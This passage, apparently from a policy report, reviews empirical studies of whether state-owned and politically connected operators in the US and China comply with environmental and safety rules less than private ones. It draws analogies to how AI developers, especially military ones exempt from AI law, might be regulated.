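Hospitals provide some evidence on how these effects balance. In Shen and Eggleston's model, managers with softer budgets put less effort into both cutting costs and improving quality, so the overall effect on patients could be good or bad. Shen and Eggleston also studied general hospitals in the United States between 1990 and 2004, using a low estimated chance of closure as the sign of a soft budget. Hospitals with softer budgets were less likely to drop services for vulnerable patients, such as treatment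 for drug addiction. They also appeared to have lower death rates among elderly heart attack patients.

*Soft Budget Constraints and Ownership*, another study of American hospitals, compared types of owner while controlling for how soft their budgets were, and ownership still seemed to matter. For-profit hospitals dropped services for vulnerable patients more often and had higher death rates, which fits Hart and colleagues' warning about excessive cost-cutting.

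These results count against the simple claim that hard budgets make organisations safer. But doctors and relatives soon notice when a heart attack patient dies, whereas neglecting to test an AI model may have no visible effect for years. Extra money may also never reach the work it was meant for. Shen and Eggleston cite research on California, where local governments cut their subsidies to public hospitals by almost as much as the hospitals gained from a state programme. A defence ministry could likewise cut its funding for a laboratory that received a separate grant for AI safety.

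*Hospital Competition with Soft Budgets*, a theoretical study, suggests that if the payer sets the right price for treatment, the best policy is never to rescue a hospital. If the price is wrong, some willingness to rescue can improve matters and reduce skimping on patients who are expensive to treat. An AI laboratory whose budget leaves out the cost of proper testing is in a similar position to an underpaid hospital. Leniency about overspending might let it finish the tests, although a realistic budget would be better.

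### Private AI companies and soft budgets

An AI company might be unable to pay for the harm it causes, a possibility the comparison so far has left out. If a company worth $50 billion caused $500 billion of damage, its owners could lose at most about $50 billion and other people would bear the rest. A state could pay much more, but sovereign immunity may prevent victims from claiming compensation. A large company can afford ordinary fines, so the limit on its owners' losses weakens deterrence mainly for the worst accidents.

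A government might also rescue a private AI company because too many others depend on it, just as the US government rescued private financial firms in the cases Maskin and Xu cite. If the armed forces or hospitals relied on one company's models, officials would hesitate to suspend the company or let it fail after a serious violation. A developer with a single very rich investor could face a soft budget constraint even without state involvement, because Dewatripont and Maskin's argument depends on how concentrated the funding is, not on who owns the funder.

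The gap between state and private developers may therefore be narrower in AI than among power stations or waterworks. A large defence contractor could be unlikely to face punishment, like a state body, and have an incentive to cut costs, like a private firm, which would make it riskier than either.

### Predictions that data can test

The theories disagree most about harms that no rule describes well:

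| What researchers can measure | Political theory and soft budgets | Hart and colleagues' theory |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of a clear rule | More at state bodies | Little difference, because the rule leaves less room to cut corners |
| Penalties for the same violation | Lighter for state bodies | No prediction |
| Harm that the rules do not cover | More at state bodies if managers take less care | Less at state bodies |
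| Effect of making a rescue less likely | Managers take more care | Managers cut costs, and quality may fall |

Konisky and Teodoro used American pollution and drinking-water records to test the predictions about violations and penalties. Other researchers have examined whether Chinese firms with ties to the state receive lighter punishment.

Further comparisons could test whether state bodies break more rules because enforcement is lenient or because the state refunds their fines. If leniency is the cause, the difference should shrink when an inspector with no ties to their owner takes over. If refunds are the cause, the difference should persist under equal enforcement and shrink when managers face personal penalties. Ending an exemption should have little effect if enforcement stays weak and the state still pays the fines.

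Comparing how often public bodies and private firms break rules could mislead researchers. Public bodies often take on work that private firms avoid, such as serving poor districts or treating patients whom other hospitals reject. Public bodies might break more rules because this work is harder, so fair comparisons need operators that do similar work in similar conditions.

Records also omit violations that nobody detects. Suppose 20 of 100 state sites and 15 of 100 private sites break a rule. If inspectors catch half of the state violators and all of the private ones, they will record 10 state violations and 15 private ones, and the state sites will look safer. Deaths and independently measured pollution are harder to overlook, so they are a better test than recorded violations alone.

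## American studies of public and private operators under the same rules

Konisky and Teodoro tested their predictions on American power plants, hospitals and waterworks, where public and private owners do the same work under the same pollution laws. They knew of no earlier systematic comparison based on a theory of how governments regulate each other.

### The facilities and the models

Konisky and Teodoro used EPA records on two federal laws. The Clean Air Act limits what large facilities emit. The Safe Drinking Water Act limits contaminants in tap water and requires utilities to test for them.

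| Type of facility | Years | Total | Publicly owned | Federally owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants | 2000–2011 | 3,102 | 346 | 15 |
| Hospitals | 2000–2011 | 1,009 | 186 | 49 |
| Water utilities serving at least 10,000 people | 2010–2013 | 4,277 | 3,797 | 73 |

The researchers chose power plants and hospitals because public and private ones work in much the same way. Differences between a town's incinerator and a company's aluminium smelter would reflect the type of facility more than who owns it.

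For air pollution, they recorded whether each facility broke any rule during the year, including procedural ones, and whether regulators classed it as a high-priority violator. That label is for facilities that fail to meet core duties, usually pollution limits. In a typical year, about 11 per cent of facilities broke a rule and about 5 per cent were high-priority violators. For water, they counted health violations, in which a utility exceeds a contaminant limit or omits a required treatment, and monitoring violations, in which it fails to take samples, analyse them properly or report the results on time.

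Their compliance models have this basic form:

V = a + b₁G + b₂F + b₃P + b₄L + state + year

where:

- V is the facility's violations this year;
- a is a constant;
- G is 1 if a government owns the facility and 0 if a private firm does;
- F is a set of facts about the facility and its county;
- P is the regulator's earlier action against the facility;
- L is the facility's violations last year;
- "state" and "year" remove differences between states and between years.

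If b₁ is positive, public facilities break the rules more often than otherwise similar private ones. Konisky and Teodoro used logistic regression for the air violations, which are yes-or-no outcomes, and negative binomial regression for the water violations, which are counts of rare events. F includes the facility's size and, for water utilities, the water source and whether the system is new. It also includes the county's unemployment, poverty, household income and racial make-up, because public hospitals, for example, may serve poorer areas.

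The enforcement models are similar but cover only facilities that had broken the rules. For air pollution, the outcomes are whether the regulator took any punitive measure, from a warning notice upwards, and whether it imposed a fine. For water, the outcome is whether the regulator took formal action, such as a citation or an order, rather than sending a letter or phoning.

### Small gaps in compliance and in fines

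| Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Published difference | Absolute difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance with air rules | 9% more likely | About 1 percentage point | Yes |
| High-priority air violator | 20% more likely | About 1 percentage point | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | 0.02 a year | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more | 0.18 a year | Yes |
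| Air violator receives a punitive measure | 1% less likely | Under 1 percentage point | No |
| Air violator receives a fine | 20% less likely | About 5 percentage points | Yes |
| Water violator faces formal action | 3% less likely | About 3 percentage points | No |

The percentages for violations are relative to the average, so they make the gaps sound larger than they are. If 50 of every 1,000 private plants were high-priority violators in a given year, about 60 of every 1,000 similar public plants would be. A public water utility would have one extra health violation every fifty years and one extra monitoring violation every five or six years. The 3 per cent figure for formal action matches the absolute gap, so it may not be a relative difference like the others.

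The monitoring result is the best evidence about management because a utility's staff mostly control whether samples are taken on time. Health violations can result from polluted rivers or other causes outside the utility's control.

Regulators acted against public and private violators of the air rules about equally often, but fined the public ones less often. This leniency is narrower than a general reluctance to punish other agencies. Regulators may be willing to issue a formal notice but reluctant to impose a fine that the public would pay.

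Konisky and Teodoro give some weight even to gaps between public and private facilities that are not statistically significant, because their records cover almost every facility rather than a sample. That is reasonable for describing those years, but a small gap could still be due to chance. The result on formal action against water utilities is therefore weak evidence about how regulators would treat public bodies elsewhere.

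The results also depend on which facilities are compared. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other type of large air polluter, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that the wider group was too varied for a clear comparison.

Most of the public owners were local governments, which have little in common with an army or an intelligence agency. Only 137 of the facilities were federal. Konisky and Teodoro found that federal facilities also broke both laws more often than private ones, but their enforcement results varied by level of government.

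### A shortage of money or a lack of fear

Konisky attributed government agencies' poorer compliance partly to how hard it is to win political support for spending, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*.

A town's waterworks might break the rules because nobody will pay for new filters. This is nearly the reverse of a soft budget constraint, where an operator breaks the rules because someone else will pay the fine. Extra funding would help the waterworks, but it could make an operator with a soft budget even less careful. A waterworks can have both problems if its council refuses to fund the filters and later covers the fine.

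Konisky and Teodoro's models cannot separate these explanations, because they control for the surrounding county's wealth but not for the operator's finances or who paid the fines. Facilities in counties with higher unemployment had more air violations and more health-related water violations, which is consistent with a shortage of money. But poverty was linked only to high-priority air violations, so the support for that explanation is modest.

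Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, suggest remedies that include subsidies for compliance, stronger political leadership in public agencies, different incentives for regulators and privatisation. In comments to Indiana University, Konisky cautioned that privatisation is "not the only solution" and that it can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure.

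### Missing tests and the size of the waterworks

Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, examined more than 317,000 drinking water systems between 1988 and 2017. Like Konisky and Teodoro, they found more health violations at public systems than at private ones, but they found fewer monitoring violations at public systems, where Konisky and Teodoro had found more.

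Fu and colleagues suspect that some private operators skip water tests to avoid discovering an expensive problem. Fixing contamination can require new pipes or treatment equipment, while a missed test usually costs little to put right. Comments in the EPA's records indicate that many private systems never submitted the samples they had missed. If those samples would have revealed contamination, private systems have more health violations than the records show. Fu and colleagues therefore do not conclude that public water is less safe.

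Size probably explains part of the disagreement over monitoring. Fu and colleagues included very small systems, whereas Konisky and Teodoro left out those serving fewer than 10,000 people. In *Public or Private Drinking Water?*, Kosec and Wallsten (2005) found that public systems had slightly more health violations and private ones slightly more monitoring violations. Both results reversed among systems serving more than 100,000 people. They concluded that without competition, ownership may "simply not matter much". *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?* covers 52,011 systems in the same four years as Konisky and Teodoro's water data. In that larger group, private systems did worse on contamination and procedures, but the gap closed as system size increased, and the largest private systems may have done better than public ones.

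Two single-state studies also differ. *Approximating Community Water System Service Areas* found that private systems in Virginia were 90 per cent more likely to have monitoring violations, but found no link between ownership and health violations. *Understanding and Improving Enforcement and Compliance with Drinking Water Standards* found that state-owned systems in Connecticut tended to have more violations.

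Some of the underlying records are unreliable too. *Private Water Utilities*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), says that the EPA does not define types of ownership for the states that supply its data, and does not check what they enter. Random errors would make public and private systems look more alike than they are, and errors that affected one group more than the other could create a false difference between them.

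### Systems that changed owners

A weakness of all these studies is that a town that has always owned its waterworks may differ from one served by a company in ways the studies do not control for, such as the age of its pipes. Sorensen Montoya (2024), in *Privatization and Quality*, avoided part of this problem by following municipal systems that private companies bought in four states. She compared the change in their water quality with the change at similar systems that stayed public, a method called difference-in-differences.

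After a sale, a system had about 1.4 fewer violations, a large fall given that the average across her sample was 1.17. An index of regulated contaminants fell by 20 per cent, and an index of those that pose an immediate threat to health fell by 30 per cent. She measured the water itself, so better paperwork is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

Her result supports the idea that public ownership was holding quality back, but it doesn't show that weak deterrence was the reason. Many towns consider selling because they cannot afford to replace old pipes, and the buyer may bring money and specialists as well as different incentives. Sorensen Montoya also found that private systems tend to charge more, which suggests that customers pay for at least some of the improvement.

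The evidence from sales is also unsettled. *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?* mentions a companion study that used similar methods and found that privatisation lowered compliance. Both results come from unpublished or working papers, so neither firmly supports a conclusion about ownership.

### How public bodies respond to punishment

Applying a law to public bodies would achieve little if fines and orders had little effect on them. Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson tested that effect using monthly records from 1997 to 2016 on 728 private and 1,787 government facilities that discharged wastewater in six states. The University of Kansas's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises their results.

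Earnhart and Jacobson found that government facilities committed fewer violations after regulators took action against them, but found no significant effect at private facilities. This contradicts the expectation that public managers have less to fear from a regulator, although the response at private facilities may have been too small or too varied to detect. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that institutional and other non-financial pressures may motivate public managers.

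Compliance also varied by type of public body. Municipal sewage works exceeded pollution limits more often than private facilities, but they reported more diligently and regulators punished them more often. Other government facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants, exceeded the limits less often than private ones, even though regulators paid them less attention. Konisky and Teodoro had found more air violations at public hospitals and power plants than at private ones, so the same kind of public facility can compare badly with private ones under one law and well under another.

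### Reactors under stronger profit incentives

American nuclear power provides a test of Hart and colleagues' warning that private owners may cut costs too far. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies known as merchant generators. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, while the merchant generators sold electricity at market prices.

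Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, describes the sellers as investor-owned utilities. Private companies therefore ran the reactors both before and after the sales, so this is not a comparison of state and private owners. The difference was how much an owner gained by running a reactor well. Under cost-based prices, customers cover much of the expense of poor management, which somewhat resembles a soft budget.

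*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared reactors before and after they were sold with reactors that utilities kept. It found that safety improved at the sold reactors, with fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Other researchers had found that output rose by about 10 percentage points after the sales, so the improvement did not come from running the reactors less.

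In an article about the study, Hausman (2014) proposed that the profit motive also favored safety. A reactor costs little to run once built, so each day of a shutdown loses the owner a lot of money. She stressed that this incentive depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. The incentive may also fail when a plant is about to shut for good, since the owner then has little future profit to protect.

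A later replication, Lei and Tsai's *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), weakens the finding. Lei and Tsai corrected what they considered errors of data and method in research on unplanned reactor shutdowns. The effect of the sales became much smaller, and it was no longer significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their objections in *Comment* (2019). The improvement is therefore doubtful, but Lei and Tsai did not find that safety got worse.

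Neither study could measure the risk of a meltdown. Hausman assumed that fires and malfunctions become more common as that risk rises. She also noted that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

### From shared rules to no rules

Every operator in these studies had a legal duty, a regulator and a public record of its violations. The studies measure how much less public bodies comply than private ones under the same rules, not the effect of having no rules. None of the operators was comparable to an intelligence agency exempt from an AI law.

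The AI developer most like the public operators in these studies is a state-owned company that sells AI to the public under the same law as its competitors, as China Telecom does. If American water utilities and hospitals are a good guide, regulators might record slightly more violations at such a company than at a private one and fine it somewhat less often. But China Telecom earns its money from customers and is far larger than a typical municipal utility, so it may not have a town's difficulty in raising money or a town's reasons for breaking rules.

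Earnhart and Jacobson's result is the most relevant to exemptions. If government facilities pollute less after a regulator punishes them, an exemption removes an effective form of pressure. The size of the loss is unknown, because they compared different levels of enforcement under one law and did not study a case with no enforcement. An agency's internal rules might also replace some of the pressure.

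A problem like the missing water samples can arise with any AI developer, public or private, because civilian laws rely heavily on developers to test their own models. A low count of reported dangers is poor evidence of safety unless somebody checks that the developer ran the tests.

Hausman's explanation for safer reactors would apply to AI only if an unsafe model stopped earning money. A reactor with a serious fault has to shut down, but a model with a hidden dangerous ability can keep attracting customers. A model that an army builds for its own use earns no money, and where the law exempts it, no outside regulator can order the army to switch it off.

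## Studies of punishment, pollution and worker deaths at Chinese firms tied to the state

China's state-owned enterprises resemble an AI developer such as China Telecom more closely than American town utilities do, and they often work in the same industries as private firms. The state that owns them also employs the regulators who inspect them. Researchers have used Chinese records to study whether regulators punish these firms more lightly, and whether the firms do more harm as a result.

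### Lighter and slower punishment

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *Selective enforcement of regulation*, studied how the China Securities Regulatory Commission, which polices the country's stock markets, punishes listed companies. They found that it punished state-owned enterprises (SOEs) more slowly and less severely than private firms for comparable offences. The higher an SOE's political rank, the more lenient the regulator was.

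The heads of Chinese state firms are ranked in the same hierarchy as government officials, and some outrank the regulators. Eaton and Kostka (2017), in *Central Protectionism in China*, report that the central government's ownership agency oversaw about 120 companies in 2010, and that the heads of 54 of them held full ministerial rank.

The study of securities penalties is fairly direct evidence of selective enforcement, because it compares similar offences. It may understate the leniency, since cases that regulators drop are left out of the comparison. But misleading investors differs from running a dangerous plant, and regulators might be less forgiving when lives are at risk.

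Environmental closures seem to fall even more heavily on private businesses. Li and Zhan (2023), in *Environmental Clientelism*, collected 46,206 punishments that provincial and city environmental bureaus reported for 2016. In 963 of these cases, the authorities temporarily or permanently closed a business, arguably the harshest penalty a firm can face. Private companies accounted for 759 of the closures and individual traders for 129. Only 6.2 per cent, or about 60, involved state-owned enterprises.

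That figure proves little unless we know how many firms were state-owned and how often they offended. Regulators were very lenient towards SOEs if SOEs committed 20 per cent of the offences serious enough for closure, but harsher on them than on private firms if they committed only 3 per cent.

Older figures on the size of the state sector leave it unclear whether the closures were lenient to state-owned enterprises (SOEs). In industrial data for 2002 to 2007, SOEs made up on average about 8 or 9 per cent of the firms in an industry, according to Maurel and Pernet-Coudrier (2020) in *New Evidence on the Soft Budget Constraint*, a working paper. But they produced about 29 per cent of industrial revenue in 2005 and a similar share over the next few years, as Tuo Zhang (2021) calculates in *Industrial Ownership and Environmental Performance Revisited*. The closures look roughly proportionate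 to SOEs' share of firms but lenient relative to their share of revenue. Neither comparison accounts for how often SOEs broke the rules.

Firm size may also explain part of the pattern. Li and Zhan interviewed business owners, officials and others about three industrial cities, and found that large private firms could also soften environmental enforcement. Local officials protected these firms in return for the taxes and growth they brought. Small firms had to lobby through business associations, and usually succeeded only if larger members supported them. Whoever owns it, a steelworks can employ thousands of people, so closing it can harm a city much more than closing a workshop.

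### Sulphur targets after 2006

Lenient punishment matters for safety only if firms behave worse because of it. A change in China's policy on sulphur dioxide pollution let researchers study firms' behaviour directly. The gas comes mainly from burning coal, damages the lungs and causes acid rain.

China's five-year plan for 2001 to 2005 called for a 10 per cent cut in sulphur dioxide emissions. Maurel and Pernet-Coudrier calculate that emissions in the cities they studied rose by 45 per cent instead. The plan for 2006 to 2010 set the same national goal, but this time local officials' promotion depended partly on meeting it, and emissions fell by 13 per cent. *Effectiveness and cost of air pollution* (2018) describes how the government divided the national goal into provincial targets that varied widely.

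Maurel and Pernet's *New evidence on the soft budget constraint* (2020), the published version of the working paper, used those differences as a natural experiment. The targets applied to provinces, so the researchers estimated one for each city. In the working paper, they did this by dividing each province's target among its cities according to how much of the province's polluting industry each city had. If the targets worked, emissions after 2006 should have fallen most in the cities with the largest targets. Maurel and Pernet tested this separately for cities where SOEs dominated industry and for other cities.

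In the other cities, an average target led to a cut of about 4.9 per cent. The SOE-dominated cities made no comparable cut, although their targets were slightly larger on average. Maurel and Pernet conclude that SOEs still had soft budgets, so the new targets put little pressure on their managers.

The result fits that explanation, but the researchers measured emissions, not bailouts. SOEs might also have ignored the targets because local officials lacked the power to enforce them, which would be selective enforcement rather than a soft budget. The researchers also compared cities rather than firms, so they cannot tell which firms in an SOE-dominated city failed to cut emissions.

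The working paper came closer to firm-level evidence by comparing industries within cities. It used a list of 175 cities that the government had put under special sulphur controls in 1998. After 2005, emissions from the dirtiest industries fell in those cities relative to cleaner industries and to other cities, but the effect shrank as the state's share of an industry rose. Maurel and Pernet-Coudrier describe the effect as 42 per cent smaller in industries with a large state share. That understates their result, because their estimates imply that the effect disappears once SOEs produce about 23 per cent of an industry's output.

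However, the working paper's data end in 2007, only two years into the plan. The relative fall in the cities under special controls was almost as large by 2005, before the plan began, as by 2007, and neither estimate is statistically significant. Some of the fall that looks like an effect of the new targets may therefore have begun before them.

The policy as a whole may also have changed emissions less than the national totals imply. *Regulation, Emissions and Productivity* (Callaway, Li and colleagues, 2024) found only modest changes in manufacturers' average and total sulphur emissions under the plan. If private firms responded only a little, the gap between them and SOEs cannot have been very large.

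### State-owned firms that cut more

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2025) studied the same pollutant in the same decade and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *State Ownership and Cost-effectiveness of Environmental Policies*, they used official records of individual manufacturers' emissions and output from 2001 to 2009 and found that SOEs cut their emissions more than private firms did in response to government mandates.

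State-owned enterprises (SOEs) reduced pollution mainly by investing in equipment, while private firms mainly produced less. Fan and colleagues estimate that removing one more unit of pollution cost an average private firm more than nine times as much as an average SOE. They suggest that freer financial markets could affect private firms' costs and make the policy more cost-effective. A private firm that cannot borrow to buy a sulphur scrubber may have to cut production instead.

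Here a soft budget may have paid for safety rather than fines, since easy access to state banks would have helped SOEs buy the equipment. But if SOEs could remove another tonne for a ninth of what it cost private firms, the cheapest way to cut pollution further was to demand still more from SOEs, so the cost gap does not mean that they did all they should have.

Tuo Zhang examined data from 159 cities for 2003 to 2009, when the state's share of the power industry was growing again. He separated total sulphur dioxide emissions from the share removed before release, two measures that earlier researchers had often mixed up. Cities with more state ownership emitted more in total, but they also removed a larger share of the sulphur dioxide they produced.

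SOEs can remove a larger share of their pollution than private firms and still emit more, because they are concentrated in dirty industries. For example, a state power station that produces 100,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide and removes 60 per cent would emit 40,000 tonnes, while a private factory that produces 20,000 tonnes and removes 40 per cent would emit 12,000. Zhang still found higher removal rates at SOEs after accounting for firms' size and profits.

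*Are State-Owned Enterprises Good Citizens in Environmental Governance?* found that provinces where SOEs were more dominant had lower emissions, but only among provinces with few corruption investigations. That condition is hard to interpret, since few investigations may mean that officials are honest or that corruption goes uninvestigated.

| Study | What it compares | Finding on sulphur dioxide |
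|---|---|---|
| Maurel and Pernet | Cities | SOE-dominated cities did not cut in response to targets; others did |
| Maurel and Pernet-Coudrier | Industries within cities | Stricter controls had less effect where SOEs produced more of the output |
| Tuo Zhang | Cities | More state ownership went with higher emissions and higher removal rates |
| *Are State-Owned Enterprises Good Citizens in Environmental Governance?* | Provinces | More SOE dominance went with lower emissions in some provinces |
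| Fan and colleagues | Individual firms | SOEs cut more than private firms, and at lower cost |

Zhang's distinction could explain part of the disagreement. A city dominated by SOEs might install scrubbers and still show no fall in emissions because its power stations and steelworks were expanding. But the distinction cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Fan and colleagues found larger cuts in emissions at SOEs as well as higher removal rates. Their study deserves more weight on how owners differ, because they observed firms rather than whole cities. The evidence on sulphur therefore does not support a general claim that Chinese SOEs pollute more because the state owns them.

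### Central companies that ignored regulators

Eaton and Kostka compiled 2,370 reported violations of environmental rules between 2004 and 2016 by the most powerful SOEs, those owned by the central government, and their subsidiaries. Most of the cases came from the reports of local environmental bureaus. Six companies, four in electricity and two in oil and gas, accounted for 62 per cent of them. The violations ranged from starting a project without an environmental assessment to fatal accidents. In 2013, one of the six, the oil company Sinopec, received an award for environmental responsibility ten days after a leak from its pipeline in the city of Qingdao caught fire and exploded, killing 62 people.

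Eaton and Kostka acknowledge that their totals cannot show whether central SOEs behave worse than other firms. These companies are enormous and work in industries that pollute heavily. Electricity generation accounted for 45 per cent of the cases, and Tuo Zhang calculates that SOEs earned 86 per cent of the power industry's revenue in 2009. Almost any list of violations by Chinese power stations would therefore name mainly state companies.

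Eaton and Kostka's study, which drew on more than 190 interviews with officials, managers and others, is more informative about how these companies resisted regulators. In a district of Shanxi province, officials wanted two state-owned power companies to use less energy. They appealed to the city, then the province, and finally the parent company's headquarters in Beijing, without success. The officials' dependence on the companies they regulated was extreme, since they worried that the companies might cut off the district's electricity if pushed too hard.

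Orders from higher levels of government did not always work. The steelmaker Angang refused to replace substandard ovens and dust filters, then ignored a provincial order to stop production. The oil company PetroChina was the largest employer and taxpayer in Lanzhou, a city in the north-west. It had four serious pollution incidents there in 2014 and received no fine or criminal charge for any of them.

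Some regulators did punish central SOEs. After an accident at a Sinopec plant in the city of Anqing in 2013, the local bureau fined the company RMB 90,000. This was one of the first such penalties, though trivial for a company of Sinopec's size. The plant's general manager held a political post in the city, but the bureau's new head was a former vice-mayor with support from the national ministry. Eaton and Kostka doubt that a typical bureau could have done the same.

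In a dispute over oil leaks in Shaanxi province, an outside court with power over a company's money had more effect than officials' appeals through the hierarchy. A PetroChina subsidiary refused to pay more than RMB 110 million in pollution fees and RMB 850 million in compensation, and even the province's vice-governor could not get it to pay. In October 2013 officials persuaded a district court to freeze 22 of the oil field's bank accounts, and the company returned to negotiations.

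These cases are a selection, and Eaton and Kostka suspect that the successes made the news because they were rare. But the cases show that a law can fully cover a state-owned company and still have little force. This is a more serious problem than the small difference in fines that Konisky and Teodoro found in the United States.

### Deaths at politically connected firms

Workers' deaths are harder to hide than pollution violations. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) counted 1,332 worker deaths between 2008 and 2013 at 276 listed Chinese firms in construction, mining, chemicals and other hazardous industries.

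Fisman and Wang counted a firm as connected if one of its most senior managers had been a mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or an official of similar or higher rank. Connected firms had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at other firms. For a firm with 50,000 workers, that is about four deaths a year instead of one.

Connected firms were also larger, so the researchers controlled for sales, profits, industry, province and other factors. The death rate at connected firms was still two to three times as high as at unconnected ones. The researchers then followed firms that gained or lost a connected manager, and found that the same firm had more deaths in the years when it had one. This comparison rules out many explanations based on fixed differences between firms, such as one firm having an unusually dangerous mine.

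Firms choose their managers, which could still explain the gap in deaths. A firm might hire a former mayor when it is about to start risky work. Fisman and Wang think this unlikely, since a manager hired to handle the consequences of accidents should have limited investors' losses. Instead, within 30 trading days of a fatal accident, the shares of connected firms had fallen about 8 per cent further than those of other firms. Connected firms might also have hidden more deaths, but that would make the true gap wider. The gap was just as clear for accidents that killed at least three people, which are harder to conceal.

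The proposed explanation is that connections keep inspectors away. Among the firms whose status changed, newspapers reported no major safety violations in years when a firm was connected and nobody died. They reported violations in 4.6 per cent of the years when a firm had no connection and nobody died. Such reports were rare, so the difference could be due to chance. In years with a death, the rate was about 16 per cent with or without a connection. Connections therefore seem to have protected firms before an accident but not afterwards.

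Managers faced few personal consequences after fatal accidents. In 26 cases, a firm's connected managers left in the year after the accident, and in 19 of those cases they moved to other senior posts.

Of the Chinese studies, Fisman and Wang's comes closest to the kind of harm that AI safety rules address, but it measured connections rather than state ownership. The state held larger stakes in connected firms, about 30 per cent on average against 17 per cent in other firms. After controlling for those stakes, the researchers still found an effect of connections, but they found no consistent link between the stakes and deaths. The study is therefore not evidence that state-owned firms are more dangerous. Its findings apply just as well to a private contractor whose managers used to work in government, a common arrangement in the defence industry.

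### Whether a political priority makes the difference

State firms might meet targets the leadership cares about and neglect whatever the leadership does not measure. That would explain how the same companies could install sulphur scrubbers and ignore a local inspector.

Tuo Zhang's results give this idea some support. A subsidy for removing sulphur had a larger effect on removal rates than state ownership did, but SOEs responded to it significantly less than private firms did. He concludes that removing sulphur was "to some extent a political mission" for SOEs, which they pursued for reasons other than profit.

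Worker safety is a second example. From 2005, some provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which barred promotion for officials who exceeded a limit on deaths. Fisman and Wang found that in provinces that introduced the rules during their study, death rates fell by 86 per cent at connected firms and 30 per cent at others. Deaths were falling nationally at the time, and provinces chose when to act, so the rules may not explain the whole decline. But the fall was still much larger at connected firms after the researchers allowed for trends within each province, which suggests that inspectors had been lenient with these firms and stopped when their own careers were at risk.

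The same rules may have shifted the harm elsewhere. After they took effect, connected firms began receiving fewer pollution fines than other firms. Fisman and Wang suspect that the firms began using their influence to escape environmental inspectors instead. The fines could also have fallen because the firms polluted less.

Several findings count against the idea. Cutting sulphur emissions was the clearest environmental priority of the period, yet Maurel and Pernet found no cut in SOE-dominated cities. *Are State-Owned Enterprises Good Citizens in Environmental Governance?* tested whether assessing officials against targets changed the effect of SOE dominance on emissions, and found no clear sign that it did. Many of the violations in Eaton and Kostka's list were also failures to control sulphur. In Inner Mongolia, officials found in 2014 that a subsidiary of the power company Huaneng was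 collecting a subsidy for sulphur equipment that it did not run properly. They cut the subsidy and fined the company RMB 17 million. A firm can thus appear to meet a priority target by installing equipment, even if it does not use it properly.

Part of the difficulty is that the Chinese state has many priorities and different offices promote different ones. According to Eaton and Kostka, the agency overseeing central SOEs judged managers mainly on profit and growth, and added energy saving and emissions to its assessments only in 2010. A personnel manager at a state oil company told them shortly afterwards that environmental performance still mattered little for promotion. Managers may give little weight to a national target until it affects their own assessments.

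A proper test would follow the same firms on one harm that the leadership had made a priority and another that it had not. None of these studies does that, so the idea is plausible but unproven. A target for AI safety would probably have to count something easier to observe than danger, such as completed tests or published documents. If the idea is right, a state-owned developer could meet such a target as Huaneng's subsidiary did, by having the equipment and not using it.

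### Making managers personally accountable

In 2016 China began introducing an accountability system for SOE managers. Those responsible for irregular business decisions or investments could face pay cuts, dismissal or a ban from the industry, even after they had left the company. The central government told every level of government that owned companies to set up such a system by 2020. By 2021 all 31 mainland provinces and 135 cities had done so.

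In *Executive Accountability Systems and the Environmental Violations of State-Owned Enterprises in China*, Liu, Chen and Xu (2025) studied listed companies in heavily polluting industries from 2013 to 2021. Because the accountability system reached SOEs at different times, they could compare the change in violations at SOEs after it reached them with the change at firms it did not yet cover.

The system lowered a firm's chance of committing an environmental violation in a given year by 2.81 percentage points, a large effect given that the sample average was 4.8 per cent. Violations did not change significantly in the year of adoption but fell in the following years. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. When Liu and colleagues assigned the adoption dates at random 1,000 times, the effect disappeared, as it should if the real dates mattered.

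They also found that SOEs covered by the system had better internal controls, spent more on environmental protection and applied for more environmental patents. These changes could explain the fall in violations, but the study shows only that the changes followed the reform, and the evidence on internal controls is statistically weak.

Other reforms make the size of the effect less certain. A tougher environmental law took effect in 2015, and the central government began sending inspection teams to the provinces. Changes that affected all firms equally would not distort the comparison, but inspectors could have caused part of the fall if they paid special attention to SOEs or reached some regions before others. The data also include only violations that environmental bureaus disclosed, so firms that became better at hiding offences would appear to have improved.

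Liu and colleagues' finding fits the prediction from the theory of soft budgets that personal penalties work where fines on a state firm do not. It also suggests that the 19 cases in which connected managers moved to new senior jobs after a fatal accident were part of the problem, since those managers had faced little penalty for the deaths.

The state carried out the reform as the companies' owner, not through an outside regulator. The agency that oversees central SOEs set up two departments to run it, and local governments applied it to their own companies. The effect was stronger at firms with weaker supervision, including those in regions with less efficient courts. A state can therefore improve its companies' behaviour through internal rules, even where outside enforcement is poor.

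But environmental bureaus outside the companies recorded the violations. Without their records, neither the owners nor the researchers could have known whether violations had fallen. An AI laboratory exempt from civilian safety rules could adopt the same personal penalties for its managers, but no outside inspector would find the offences that should trigger them.

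## Case histories: nuclear weapons plants, military aircraft and army laboratories

The American and Chinese statistics come from operators covered by law. Operators outside such laws seldom publish comparable records, but some of their failures have led to lawsuits and official inquiries. The US nuclear weapons plants and the Army's helicopters operated under exemptions. The Army's anthrax laboratory at Dugway had no exemption, so its failure shows what can go wrong when the rules apply but enforcement is weak.

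### Weapons plants that supervised themselves

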